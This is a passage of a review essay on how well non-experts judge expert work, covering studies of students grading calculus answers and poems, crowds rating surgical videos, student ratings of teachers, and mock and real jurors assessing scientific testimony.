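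These cues worked because students who understood the function also tended to write more and present their answers better. They don't help with an answer that is well presented but wrong. One expert rejected an answer because it stated that the function was continuous everywhere, which someone who has never studied calculus couldn't check. The cues would also become less useful if students learned what the outsiders looked for, since filling the page is easier than understanding the function.

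One student complained that at least half of the answers they had read made the same mistake about continuity, and that the people who wrote them would probably mark a correct answer wrong. The students' judgements still correlated highly with the experts', which suggests that this did less damage than the student feared. Self-interest also biased the students' choices. The software occasionally showed them their own answer alongside someone else's, and they chose their own all 29 times. Jones and Alcock excluded those choices.

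Presentation is not always such a good guide to quality. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) describes a 2021 study in which mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compared written explanations of what a mathematical proof is. The two groups' scores correlated only modestly, and the non-mathematicians did not produce a reliable ranking.

### Poems and stories

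*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) compared published poets' and students' ratings of 205 science fiction poems, each three lines long and written by a college student in ten minutes. Ten poets and 106 other students rated the poems' creativity from 1 to 6, using their own idea of what is creative. The correlation between the poets' average ratings and the students' was only 0.22.

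The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 compared with the poets' 3.09. But Kaufman and colleagues report an average student rating of 6.88 for one poem, which is impossible on a six-point scale, so this difference may not be accurate.

Individual students agreed with each other very little. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two students' ratings had a correlation of about 0.12, compared with about 0.3 for two poets. This cannot explain the result, because averaging so many students removed most of the noise and gave their average a reliability of 0.935, higher than the poets' 0.832. As a group, the students had a stable view of which poems were creative, but it mostly differed from the poets' view.

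The results for poems suggest a limit to Sajjadi and colleagues' idea that peer grading works better on matters of taste, because averaging novices' scores cannot remove a preference that most novices share and most experts don't.

It is debatable whether the students were wrong. Kaufman and colleagues treat experts as the final judges of creativity, so by their definition the students' ratings were inaccurate. But preferring a different poem from the poets is not a mistake in the way that calling a discontinuous function continuous is. A later paper, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009), suggests that novices' ratings may be good measures of something else, such as commercial appeal.

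That paper repeated the comparison with short stories, which college students had again written in ten minutes. This time, the novices' ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of ten experienced writers. Kaufman and colleagues had thought novices might do better with stories because most students know fiction better than poetry. Novices may also have done better because stories can differ a great deal in length and fluency, surface cues that vary little among poems of fewer than 17 syllables. The researchers still recommended caution, because they wanted a correlation of about 0.90 before using novices' ratings to score individual work.

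Some expertise in a related field may not be enough. In an older study of children's collages that Kaufman and colleagues discuss, psychologists' ratings correlated at 0.44 with artists' ratings, and art teachers' ratings correlated at 0.65. The study had only 22 collages. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, suggest using people with partial expertise as a compromise when experts are hard to find.

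### Half an hour of training

If novices and experts have different standards, showing novices the experts' standards might help. Attali (2016) tried this with essays from a college-level exam in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*. He recruited 48 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They scored 20 essays from 1 to 6 and, immediately after each one, saw the correct score, which was based on the average from 16 experienced raters. The session took 32 minutes on average. Eighteen people passed an accuracy threshold, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback.

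The new raters did nearly as well as the experienced ones. The typical new rater's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the experienced raters' average, compared with 0.88 for the typical experienced rater. This comparison favours the experienced raters, because each one's own scores were part of the average. Attali found no significant difference between the groups in how well their scores predicted the quality of a second essay by the same writer or the writer's results on a reading and reasoning test. The new raters' scores were less closely related to essay length than the experienced raters' scores were, so the new raters were not simply rewarding longer essays.

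It is less clear that the training was responsible. More than 60% of the recruits failed the test, so the study compared experienced raters with the best of the novices. Among the 14 who continued, those who had scored better in training were more accurate afterwards, with a correlation of 0.73. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and Attali accepts that the successful recruits may have already been good judges and learned nothing from the training.

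He thinks this unlikely, partly because of a 1961 study in which 53 untrained readers scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale. Every essay received at least five different scores, and 94% received seven or more. The scores Attali's new raters gave an essay never covered more than three neighbouring points. His group was smaller and his scale shorter, which would reduce the spread anyway, but the difference is large enough to suggest that feedback taught people what each score meant. Even if the session only identified good judges, it took just half an hour, which is useful for anyone who needs a lot of grading done. Experts still had to score the 20 training essays first.

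Help from a language model can also bring novices' scores closer to experts'. In a 2024 experiment, it raised novices' agreement on essay scores from 0.53 to 0.66 on weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The novices may not have become better judges, since they could have achieved the same improvement by copying the model's scores if those were more accurate than their own.

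### What examiners notice, and how far they agree

Experts may also respond to surface cues. Chambers and Cunningham tested this with 40 papers from a physical education exam for 16-year-olds. They chose ten papers for each of four features that should not affect the mark: messy presentation, hard-to-read handwriting, poor spelling and grammar, and questions left blank rather than answered wrongly. For three of the features, volunteers copied each paper twice in their own handwriting, once faithfully and once with only that feature changed. For handwriting, they made just one faithful copy, because copying already changed the handwriting. If a paper's score differed between versions, the feature was probably the reason.

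Thwaites and colleagues cite this study and two others as evidence that graders rarely consider features such as crossings-out, handwriting and layout when they compare work. In one of the others, 93.5% of graders' comments were about relevant qualities such as argument and organisation. Experiments can also detect influences that graders don't notice or don't want to admit. In an earlier experiment with chemistry papers, spelling and grammar made little difference. Papers with blank answers ranked lower than papers with wrong ones by the equivalent of about two marks, even though both kinds of answer earn nothing, but this effect was not statistically significant. These findings come mostly from teachers and examiners, who can judge the content, whereas Jones and Alcock's outsiders had little except presentation to go on.

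Even experts who ignore surface cues often disagree. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), experienced examiners marked English essays by 16-year-olds. In one method, they gave each essay a broad level for content and another for technical accuracy, rather than an exact mark. With this method, one examiner's score had a reliability of 0.63, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with a single examiner's at only about 0.79. Averaging three examiners' scores raised the reliability to 0.84, and averaging five raised it to 0.90.

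The examiners also judged similar essays in pairs. With about 19 comparisons per essay, reliability was 0.87. The scores correlated at 0.74 with the students' marks on another essay, compared with 0.71 for the average of three level-based scores. But Walland and Benton estimate that comparing 1,000 essays this way would take 568 hours, while giving each essay three level-based scores would take 157 and ordinary marking by one examiner would take 149. They suggest that comparative judgement may work well partly because many people look at each piece of work, which is also possible without comparing pairs.

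The TOEFL crowd reached a reliability of 0.944 with about 15 comparisons per essay, whereas the professional examiners reached 0.82 with 14. The crowd was probably not better at judging essays. Its essays covered a much wider range of ability, and its software chose each pair using the results so far, a method that several studies have found inflates reliability. The examiners compared random pairs.

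## Crowds rating surgeons and students rating teachers

Online workers who could not perform an operation have given surgeons scores close to those of expert surgeons. Students watch their teachers for months, yet their ratings are a poor guide to how much they have learned. Part of the difference arises because researchers mostly checked the crowds' scores against experts' opinions and the students' ratings against exam results.

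### Rating a surgeon from a short video

Trainee surgeons need feedback from experts, who have little time and may already have an opinion of the trainee. In crowd-sourced assessment, dozens of anonymous online workers instead watch a video, usually a few minutes long, and rate qualities such as depth perception, efficiency and bimanual dexterity (how well the two hands work together). They score each quality from 1 to 5, using a scale that describes what different levels look like. The scale for depth perception ranges from low marks for repeatedly overshooting the target with an instrument to high marks for moving straight to it.

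In an early study, *Crowd-Sourcing Assessment of Technical Skills (C-SATS)*, Chen, White and colleagues had three groups rate one video on three such qualities, for a total score of up to 15. One survey question also tested whether graders could tell a good surgeon from a poor one. The video's average score was 12.11 from ten expert surgeons, 12.21 from 501 Mechanical Turk workers, and 12.06 from 110 Facebook users. The experts' ratings took 28 days to arrive, and the Mechanical Turk ratings took five.

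These averages are very close, but the study used only one video, so it can't show whether the crowd's scores rise and fall with skill. A crowd that gave every surgeon 12 would have come just as close. The study is more useful for estimating how many graders a video needs. The margin of error on the Mechanical Turk average implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so one worker's score is unreliable. The average of 30 workers would usually be within a point of what a very large crowd would give, and many later studies used about 30. Early researchers paid 50 cents a rating on Mechanical Turk, and at that rate 30 ratings cost $15 a video.

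Later studies used more surgeons. For *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* (2015), 49 surgeons each performed two robotic surgery drills, and 30 crowd workers and three experts rated the videos. *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (Olsen, Genét and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies of this kind. The ordinary correlations that studies reported between crowd and expert ratings ranged from 0.7 to 0.95. Six studies found a questionable correlation or none.

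Other studies in the review reported Cronbach's alpha, with values from 0.72 to 0.95. Alpha looks like a correlation but is usually higher than the correlation between the same scores. For two sets of scores with equal variance, alpha is their correlation adjusted by the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2, so an alpha of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.56.

### From drills to real operations

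In a harder test, some of the same researchers recruited 149 people from a Danish panel of volunteer patients to watch five-minute videos of surgeons removing a prostate on a simulator (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023, *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*). Five of the surgeons had never performed robotic surgery, five had done other robotic operations, and five were experienced in this one. The laypeople's assessments could therefore be checked against the surgeons' experience as well as the opinions of two trained experts.

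The volunteers gave the experienced surgeons higher average scores than the novices on all three parts of the operation, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. When asked whether they would trust each surgeon to operate on them, they said yes 49% of the time for novices and 52% for experienced surgeons. The 25 volunteers with some healthcare education agreed with the experts slightly less than the others did. The two experts could tell novices from experienced surgeons but could not reliably tell either group from the one in between. With five surgeons in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to judge skill among the volunteers, but their answers about trust give little sign of one.

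Olsen and colleagues argue that earlier studies made grading too easy. Many used basic drills, such as moving pegs, and compared beginners with far more skilled experts. A drill mostly tests control of the instruments, whereas an operation also requires planning and handling complications. A layperson can see that a cut is smooth without knowing whether it is in the right place.

Real operations on the oesophagus gave a similarly poor result. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) cut videos of eight keyhole cancer operations, all performed by fully qualified surgeons, into eight clips each, of up to ten minutes. More than 30 crowd workers and two experts rated every clip on four qualities, for a total score between 4 and 20. The workers completed 1,984 clip ratings in less than two days. The experts took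 three and a half months to complete 128 clip ratings and 16 ratings of full-length videos.

Both groups' scores averaged exactly 14.34, a perfect match by the standard of the single-video study. But the experts' scores for individual clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, while the crowd's ranged only from 12.84 to 15.63. Averaging over 30 people narrows the range of scores because it removes more noise than averaging over two. If the crowd had seen the same differences as the experts, though, the two sets of scores should still have risen and fallen together, and they mostly didn't. Agreement on the clips was 0.18 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the top of the margin of error was 0.50. When Ketel and colleagues ranked the eight whole operations, the two groups agreed only on which was worst.

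Other studies of real operations have had mixed results. Ketel and colleagues cite Deal, Scully and colleagues (2020), who used videos of 32 operations by trainees, as an example of low agreement on complex work. But Olsen and colleagues describe an earlier study of real prostate operations in which a crowd did identify differences in skill. They suggest that the crowd may have agreed with the experts partly because the experts had no standard training in rating videos.

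### Ratings and what happens to the patient

Experts' ratings are a useful criterion only if they are related to how patients fare. *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) pooled seven studies covering at least 151 surgeons and 17,932 operations. In the largest study, 20 surgeons who performed gastric bypasses each submitted one video of their choice, which at least ten fellow surgeons rated. The researchers then looked at the results of 10,343 operations.

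Across the studies that reported it, the odds of a patient needing another operation were 56% lower with surgeons in the top quarter of the ratings than with those in the bottom quarter. Bleeding and bowel obstruction were also less common. Deaths, leaks, infections and readmissions tended to be less common too, but those differences were not statistically significant. The largest difference was in medical complications, such as pneumonia and heart problems, where the odds were 77% lower. Technical skill is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Highly rated surgeons may also choose their patients better, or work in hospitals that provide better care after the operation.

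The graders in these studies knew the operations, so we can't assume the results apply to crowds. Suppose a crowd's scores correlate with experts' scores at 0.8, and the experts' scores correlate with good outcomes at 0.4. If the crowd's scores are related to outcomes only through what the experts also noticed, their correlation with outcomes is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.87. The crowd might miss the part of the experts' judgement that matters to patients, or it might notice something useful that the experts ignore.

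Ketel and colleagues made a small direct comparison by correlating both groups' scores for the eight operations with other information, such as blood loss and operating time. A negative correlation with either means that patients of higher-rated surgeons tended to lose less blood or have shorter operations.

| Compared with | Experts' scores | Crowd's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed assessment of the full video | 0.76 | 0.19 |
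| Blood loss | −0.81 | −0.39 |
| Operating time | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Surgical team's experience | −0.09 | 0.29 |

The first row favors the experts, because the same experts made the detailed assessments and would tend to agree with themselves. The experts did better on blood loss, which is a fairer test. But with only eight operations, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the experts may simply have noticed the bleeding in the clips. Neither group's scores were closely related to operating time or experience. Judged by outcomes, both the crowd and the experts look less impressive than they did on the drills.

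### Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly?

Universities commonly use students' ratings to help decide which lecturers to promote. To test these ratings, researchers compare them with exam marks in large courses taught in several sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same exam. Comparing different courses would prove little, since courses and exams differ in difficulty. If students can recognise good teaching, sections that rate their teacher highly should also get better marks.

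An influential 1981 review of such studies found a correlation of 0.43. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 studies and found a correlation of 0.23. They argue that even this is too high, because many of the studies had ten sections or fewer. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. The published small studies therefore tend to be those that got a high correlation by luck. The two largest studies, with 190 and 119 sections, found correlations of 0.04 and −0.26.

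When Uttl and colleagues corrected for this pattern, the estimate fell to 0.12. Some sections also start with better students, who may get higher marks and rate their teachers more generously. In the 34 studies that adjusted for students' earlier results or ability, the corrected estimate was −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.07. The researchers conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. Other corrections of the same 34 studies gave similar estimates, between −0.03 and 0.08.

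Defenders of student ratings have relied on the same kind of study, and reviews quoted by Uttl and colleagues treat the older correlations as strong support for the ratings. Defenders also point out that students see far more of a teacher's work than anyone else does. Their best reply to the new figures may be that exam averages measure teaching poorly, and data from the US Air Force Academy can be used to estimate how poorly.

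*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigned students to teachers at random, so good students could not seek out popular teachers. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exam, and each teacher marked one question for the whole course, so a lenient teacher could not give their own class an advantage. A calculus teacher who was one standard deviation better than average raised students' marks by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

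That is a small effect to find in a class of 20, where chance alone shifts the average mark by about 0.22 standard deviations (1/√20). Even perfect ratings of the teachers would correlate with the marks of single classes at only about 0.22 (0.05/√(0.05² + 0.22²)). Teachers differed more in the academy's more advanced courses, where the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.5. A correlation of 0.12 could therefore come from ratings that identify effective teachers fairly well. This argument doesn't support the ratings if the true correlation is zero, as the studies that allowed for ability suggest.

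### Marks in the next course

Carrell and West got a clearer answer by combining results across each teacher's classes. Teachers with higher student ratings tended to raise marks more in the calculus course, and the correlation between their rankings on the two measures was 0.36. Because students were assigned to teachers at random, this is some of the best evidence in favour of student ratings.

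But the students also had to take later courses in mathematics, science and engineering that built on calculus. The correlation between a calculus teacher's ratings and the students' performance in those courses was −0.31. The teacher whose students did worst later on ranked sixth in the student ratings and seventh for results in calculus. Students of less experienced teachers tended to do better in calculus, while students of more experienced teachers did better afterwards. Every teacher saw the calculus exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced ones may have kept more strictly to what it would cover.

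The evidence that popular teachers harm later learning is weaker than the evidence that they don't help it. Ratings on all six questions the paper reports were negatively related to later performance, but only three of the relationships were significant at the 5% level. The rankings of teachers by calculus results and by later results had a correlation of −0.68, but the variances in the researchers' main model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which was not significant. An earlier version of Carrell and West's paper, which covered more subjects, describes the ratings only as "poor predictors" of achievement in later courses.

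### When learning feels like confusion

Students may rate good teaching poorly because they misjudge how much they are learning. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested this in introductory physics courses by randomly assigning students to either a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or an active class with the same material and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. In interviews reported in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that no one would correct their mistakes. Students may also mistake the ease of following a fluent lecture for learning.

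The misjudgement may fade as students get used to the method. *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*, a summary from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, notes that students can come to see its value over a semester. However, in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey about whole courses, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. That study did not compare the same material taught in two ways, so the students in the more active classes may have judged their learning correctly.

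*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment that seems to favour the students. 146 medical students had a lecture on one day and an active session on the other, in random order. In the active sessions, small teams discussed each question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test after the active session than after the lecture, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher.

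The separate results for stronger and weaker students are less reassuring. According to Boedeker and colleagues' model, the half of the class with lower marks in the previous year gained about 0.48 standard deviations on the test, and the other half gained only 0.05. Yet the stronger half's feeling of learning rose by 0.48. These students seem to have been rating how much they liked the session, which happened to be the better one for their classmates. Two of the measure's four questions asked whether they had enjoyed the session and whether they wanted all their courses taught that way.

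### Seeing a skill and judging its effects

Students can try to judge a teacher by the results, as patients judge a doctor, but it is harder to tell how much you have learned than whether a fever has ended. Students can see whether a teacher is organised and explains things clearly. The Air Force Academy's form also asked about "the instructor's effectiveness in facilitating my learning", which students can answer only by guessing how much they would have learned from someone else. Crowd workers rating surgeons have an easier job, because they can see whether an instrument hit its target and compare several surgeons doing the same task. This advantage shrinks when the operation is complex and the important decisions don't show in the surgeon's hand movements.

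The two groups might look more alike if researchers compared student ratings with expert opinion and crowd ratings with outcomes. Expert observers would also notice a clear, well-organised lecture, so student ratings could agree with theirs even if neither predicted learning. The comparison with outcomes would depend on which outcome researchers chose. The academy's students would have seemed reasonable judges of teaching if researchers had looked only at the calculus exam. Blood loss and operating time are early results, like that exam. A cancer surgeon who removes fewer lymph nodes may finish sooner and cause less bleeding, but leave some of the cancer behind.

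## Jurors weighing expert testimony

In 2019, a federal jury in California decided that the weedkiller Roundup had probably caused Edwin Hardeman's cancer. Scientists on the two sides had disagreed about whether it could. The judge later wrote that there was credible evidence for both views. In similar cases, some juries have found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer. These jurors were much like Goldman's novice, except that they had to reach a verdict and each side had hired its own experts. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) quotes Judge Learned Hand's 1901 complaint that courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge to decide a technical question, and then ask the same jurors to decide which expert is right.

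In US federal courts, a judge screens expert testimony before jurors hear it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows the testimony only if it rests on sufficient facts and sound methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a theory can be tested, how often a technique gives wrong results, whether the research has passed peer review, and whether other scientists accept it. The Court expected some bad science to reach jurors anyway, and to keep it from misleading them, it relied on cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions.

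Psychologists have spent three decades testing whether jurors can assess expert testimony. Real trials are poor tests because nobody knows the right answer, so researchers usually write a mock trial, put a known flaw into one expert's research, and see whether mock jurors notice it.

### Which flaws jurors notice

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez published one such experiment in 2009. In their mock sexual harassment case, the plaintiff's expert described a study of whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and a woman who didn't know which they had seen then interviewed them. The researchers also wrote three flawed versions:

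- In one, all the men saw sexualised advertisements. Without a control group, there was no way to tell how they would have behaved otherwise.
- In another, one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest. Any difference in behaviour could have been due to the interviewer. This is called a confound.
- In the last, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have influenced the result. This is called experimenter bias.

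People eligible for jury service rated flawed evidence lower than sound evidence only when the flaw was a missing control group. Their verdicts did not differ between versions of the evidence.

In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) tested the same flaws in a different case. They gave 223 Californians a 16-page summary of a child abuse trial, in which the defence's expert described a study of how suggestive questions affect children's memories. In that study, a medical student examined 200 ten-year-olds, and an assistant posing as a nurse then asked them about the examination. In the sound version of the study, half the children got suggestive questions and half got neutral ones.

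Again, a missing control group was the only flaw that significantly lowered the ratings, and verdicts did not change. Most jurors remembered the relevant facts but apparently didn't see why they mattered. Of those who read the version with a confound, 86% knew that the two groups of children had answered questions about different parts of the examination. Of those who read the version with experimenter bias, 90% knew that the assistant had been told what results to expect. Similarly, the outsiders could read the calculus answer that said a function was continuous everywhere, but could not recognise that it was wrong.

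The experiment doesn't prove that jurors can't detect the subtler flaws. Ratings for the two versions with those flaws did not differ significantly from ratings for the sound version, but neither did they differ significantly from ratings for the version without a control group. The experiment had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

The lack of any effect on verdicts isn't necessarily a failure either, because the expert's study was only part of the case. A juror could think it worthless and still reach the same verdict after hearing from the child, the stepfather and the police officer. In a later experiment, *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, jury-eligible people also rated strong testimony above weak testimony but didn't consistently change their verdicts to match.

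### Credentials, experience and certainty

Jurors who can't evaluate an expert's science may rely on his credentials instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people an hour-long video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. The plaintiff's expert was a professor with either a distinguished or a more modest career. He spoke either plainly, saying for instance that PCBs caused "liver disease", or technically, using words such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions contained the same information. The opposing expert was always distinguished and always spoke technically.

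When the plaintiff's expert used technical language, 91% of jurors sided with the plaintiff if the expert was distinguished and 64% if the expert was not. When the expert used plain language, the figures were 64% for the distinguished expert and 83% for the other, but this difference was not statistically significant. After technical testimony, jurors' average estimate of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer was 96% with the distinguished expert and 49% with the other.

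The difference in verdicts after technical testimony is weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues report. They give a p-value of 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand tries. But each group had only 12 to 16 people, and at that size, 91% against 64% gives a p-value nearer 0.2. The probability estimates are better evidence that credentials mattered. The jurors also did not hear a cross-examination or discuss the case, either of which might have drawn their attention back to the science.

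Jurors who cannot understand an expert's testimony have some reason to rely on the expert's credentials, which Goldman counted as evidence. But credentials are a surface cue, and a distinguished scientist can still run a bad study.

*Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) reports a larger and more realistic set of experiments. In Phoenix, 876 people watched 35- to 40-minute videos of a trial that depended on either a bite mark or fingerprints, then deliberated in groups of six to eight. In the first experiment, the examiner's experience affected the evidence's credibility more than anything else. Whether anyone had scientifically tested the examiner's method made no overall difference, even after deliberation. Schweitzer points out that there is no evidence that experienced examiners are more accurate than less experienced ones.

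Individual jurors were more than three times as likely to vote guilty when the examiner said that the defendant was definitely the source of the bite mark or fingerprint as when the examiner called it "consistent" with the defendant. Admitting that such identifications can be wrong made jurors trust bite marks less but fingerprints slightly more. Schweitzer suggests that jurors' existing beliefs about each kind of evidence affected how they interpreted the admission.

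### Do judges and lawyers catch what jurors miss?

These weaknesses would matter less if judges could keep bad science away from jurors. Kovera and McAuliff tested this in 2000 by asking judges whether they would admit an expert's study in a harassment case. McAuliff and Duckworth report that 17% would have admitted the sound study. For the flawed versions, the figures were 11% without a control group, 17% with a confound and 24% with experimenter bias. The judges would have kept out most of the bad science only because they would have kept out most of the science, good or bad. *Daubert* tells judges to consider, among other things, whether a theory is falsifiable and what the error rate is. In a national survey of state judges, just 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% understood error rates.

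Lawyers did no better with the same materials. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, an overview of Kovera's research, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, whatever the quality of the study. They rarely planned to question the study's design, and did so as often when it was sound as when it was flawed. Lawyers are paid to oppose the other side's expert, so a judge can learn little from their objections about whether the expert's research is sound.

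This also limits cross-examination, since a lawyer can't expose a flaw without noticing it. When researchers wrote the questions, a scientifically informed cross-examination helped mock jurors recognise a missing control group. It did not help them recognise a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to measure, or a psychological test that gave inconsistent results.

In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one with much stronger research than the other. All the jurors heard lawyers question the experts about matters such as their credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker research. Those who heard about the flaws were more likely to side with the expert whose research was stronger.

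Surprisingly, juries were more likely to choose the stronger expert when the jurors who already favoured that expert spent more of their deliberation time on credentials and similar matters, and less on the research. Salerno and colleagues think these arguments persuaded jurors who had not followed the science. Such arguments improve accuracy when they favour the stronger expert, but jurors who support the weaker expert could make them too.

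### When experts contradict each other

A second expert seems a better safeguard than a lawyer, because an expert should know the flaws in the first one's research. Plans to have AI models argue in front of a weaker judge depend on a similar hope. Levett and Kovera tested this safeguard in 2008 with a written trial in which the defence's expert had done either good or flawed research. The prosecution called either no expert, an expert who gave ordinary testimony, or an expert who specifically criticised the defence expert's methods.

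Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, regardless of whether the defence's research was sound or whether the prosecution's expert had criticised it. The prosecution's expert had made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general. McAuliff and Duckworth note that jurors rated the sound research somewhat higher than the flawed research when the prosecution's expert discussed its methods, but the difference was only marginally significant.

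An opposing expert can make jurors more sceptical without making them more sensitive to the quality of the research. Suppose that 70% of jurors believe an expert with good research and 60% believe one with bad research. If an opposing expert makes jurors more sceptical of both, the figures might fall to 45% and 35%, which leaves the gap at ten points. If the opposing expert helped jurors to see the flaws, belief in the good research would stay near 70% and only belief in the bad research would fall.

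Many experiments in which opposing experts seem to succeed can't distinguish between these two effects. Hans describes an experiment in which a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it ruled out the defendant. Testimony about the method's error rates had less effect. In another experiment, an expert on the limitations of matching bullets to guns reduced the impact of the prosecution's firearms examiner. But to show that jurors had become better judges of evidence, researchers would also need to check that the same testimony does less damage to good evidence.

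The best result for opposing experts came from a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw in the research and explain why it undermined the conclusion, and this made jurors sensitive to the quality of the research. The testimony was more like a lesson than an ordinary rebuttal, and lessons also worked for Kruger and Dunning's weakest students.

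### A DNA trial with 480 jurors

*Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007), the largest of these studies to measure what jurors understood, is more encouraging. It recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware and formed them into 60 juries. The jurors watched a filmed trial, based on a real case, of a man accused of bank robbery. The police had found two hairs in a sweatshirt the robber threw away, and the hairs' mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's.

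Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell's nucleus and passes from mother to child, so everyone in the same maternal line normally shares it. It can rule out most people but, unlike nuclear DNA, can't identify a single person. Most of the jurors had never heard of it.

After the testimony, jurors answered an average of 5.6 out of eight factual questions correctly. Since most of the questions were true or false, someone who guessed every time would get about four. The average rose slightly, to 5.8, after the jurors deliberated. Some of that gain may have come from answering the same questions twice, because no group retook the test without deliberating. According to Hans's later review, jurors with less formal education gained the most. Education still affected scores more than deliberation did.

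Hans and colleagues also tested whether jurors could use what they had learned about inheritance to reach a conclusion that no expert or lawyer pointed out. The defendant mentioned a half-brother who lived nearby. The half-brother had the same father but a different mother, so he could not have been the source of the hairs. After deliberation, 90% of jurors had worked this out. Nearly all the juries discussed the half-brother, and jurors readily accepted the explanation when somebody gave it.

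Jurors did less well when the two sides disagreed. Some people carry more than one version of their mitochondrial DNA (heteroplasmy), so the FBI did not rule out a man whose DNA differed from the sample at just one position. But its analyst counted only exact matches when he said that only one man in 5,072 would match. The defence's expert correctly objected that near matches should count too. The prosecutor replied that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because nobody had shown that the defendant had it, but the objection did not depend on whether he had it.

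About two thirds of jurors answered this question correctly after deliberation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In recordings of the deliberations, several jurors accepted the prosecutor's mistake, and one concluded from it that the hairs were 99.98% certain to be the defendant's. So the jurors could learn a new subject in an hour and draw simple conclusions from it, but they had more trouble with the kind of dispute that experts are usually called to settle.

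Jurors with more reservations about science also scored lower, even after allowing for education. Those who understood the DNA evidence better thought the defendant more likely to be guilty. People who made at least two correct statements when defining mitochondrial DNA put the probability of guilt at 74% on average, compared with 55% among those who made none. Hans and colleagues can't say whether understanding the evidence made people trust it or distrusting it made them pay less attention.

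### What real trials show

Researchers can't give real juries a flawed study, but they can ask the judge what verdict he or she would have reached. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel found that judges agreed with juries in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. Hans reports that later studies also found substantial agreement. When judge and jury disagree in a criminal case, the jury has usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Most disagreements occur where the evidence could support either verdict.

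Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If judges and juries each independently convicted three quarters of defendants, they would agree 62.5% of the time. In civil cases, if each independently found for the plaintiff half the time, they would agree 50% of the time. A 78% agreement rate is therefore more impressive for civil trials than for criminal ones.

Kalven and Zeisel and two later studies found that judges and juries agree no less often in complex cases. Hans argues that if juries were going wrong because they didn't understand the evidence, they should disagree with judges more often when the evidence is hard. This assumes that judges understand hard evidence well, but judges in the experiments missed the same flaws as jurors, and only about 7% of federal judges studied science or technology as their main subject at college. Agreement between judges and juries could therefore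 partly reflect shared error. For example, if both trusted the expert with the better credentials, they would agree even when that expert was wrong.

Hans defends comparing juries with judges because the realistic alternative to a jury is a judge, not a panel of scientists. She also points out that a fair verdict may not require a scientist's understanding. In one trade secrets case, the jurors seemed mystified by the chemistry, yet all but one of the verdicts they favoured were sensible.

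Recordings of real deliberations are better evidence of how jurors think. Shari Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Only 5.8% of the jurors' 257 questions to experts were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. In the deliberations, jurors tried to work out whether the experts were correct, and those who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to be the most influential. These findings differ from those of Cooper and colleagues' experiment, although people who ask sensible questions about causes may still miss a confound.

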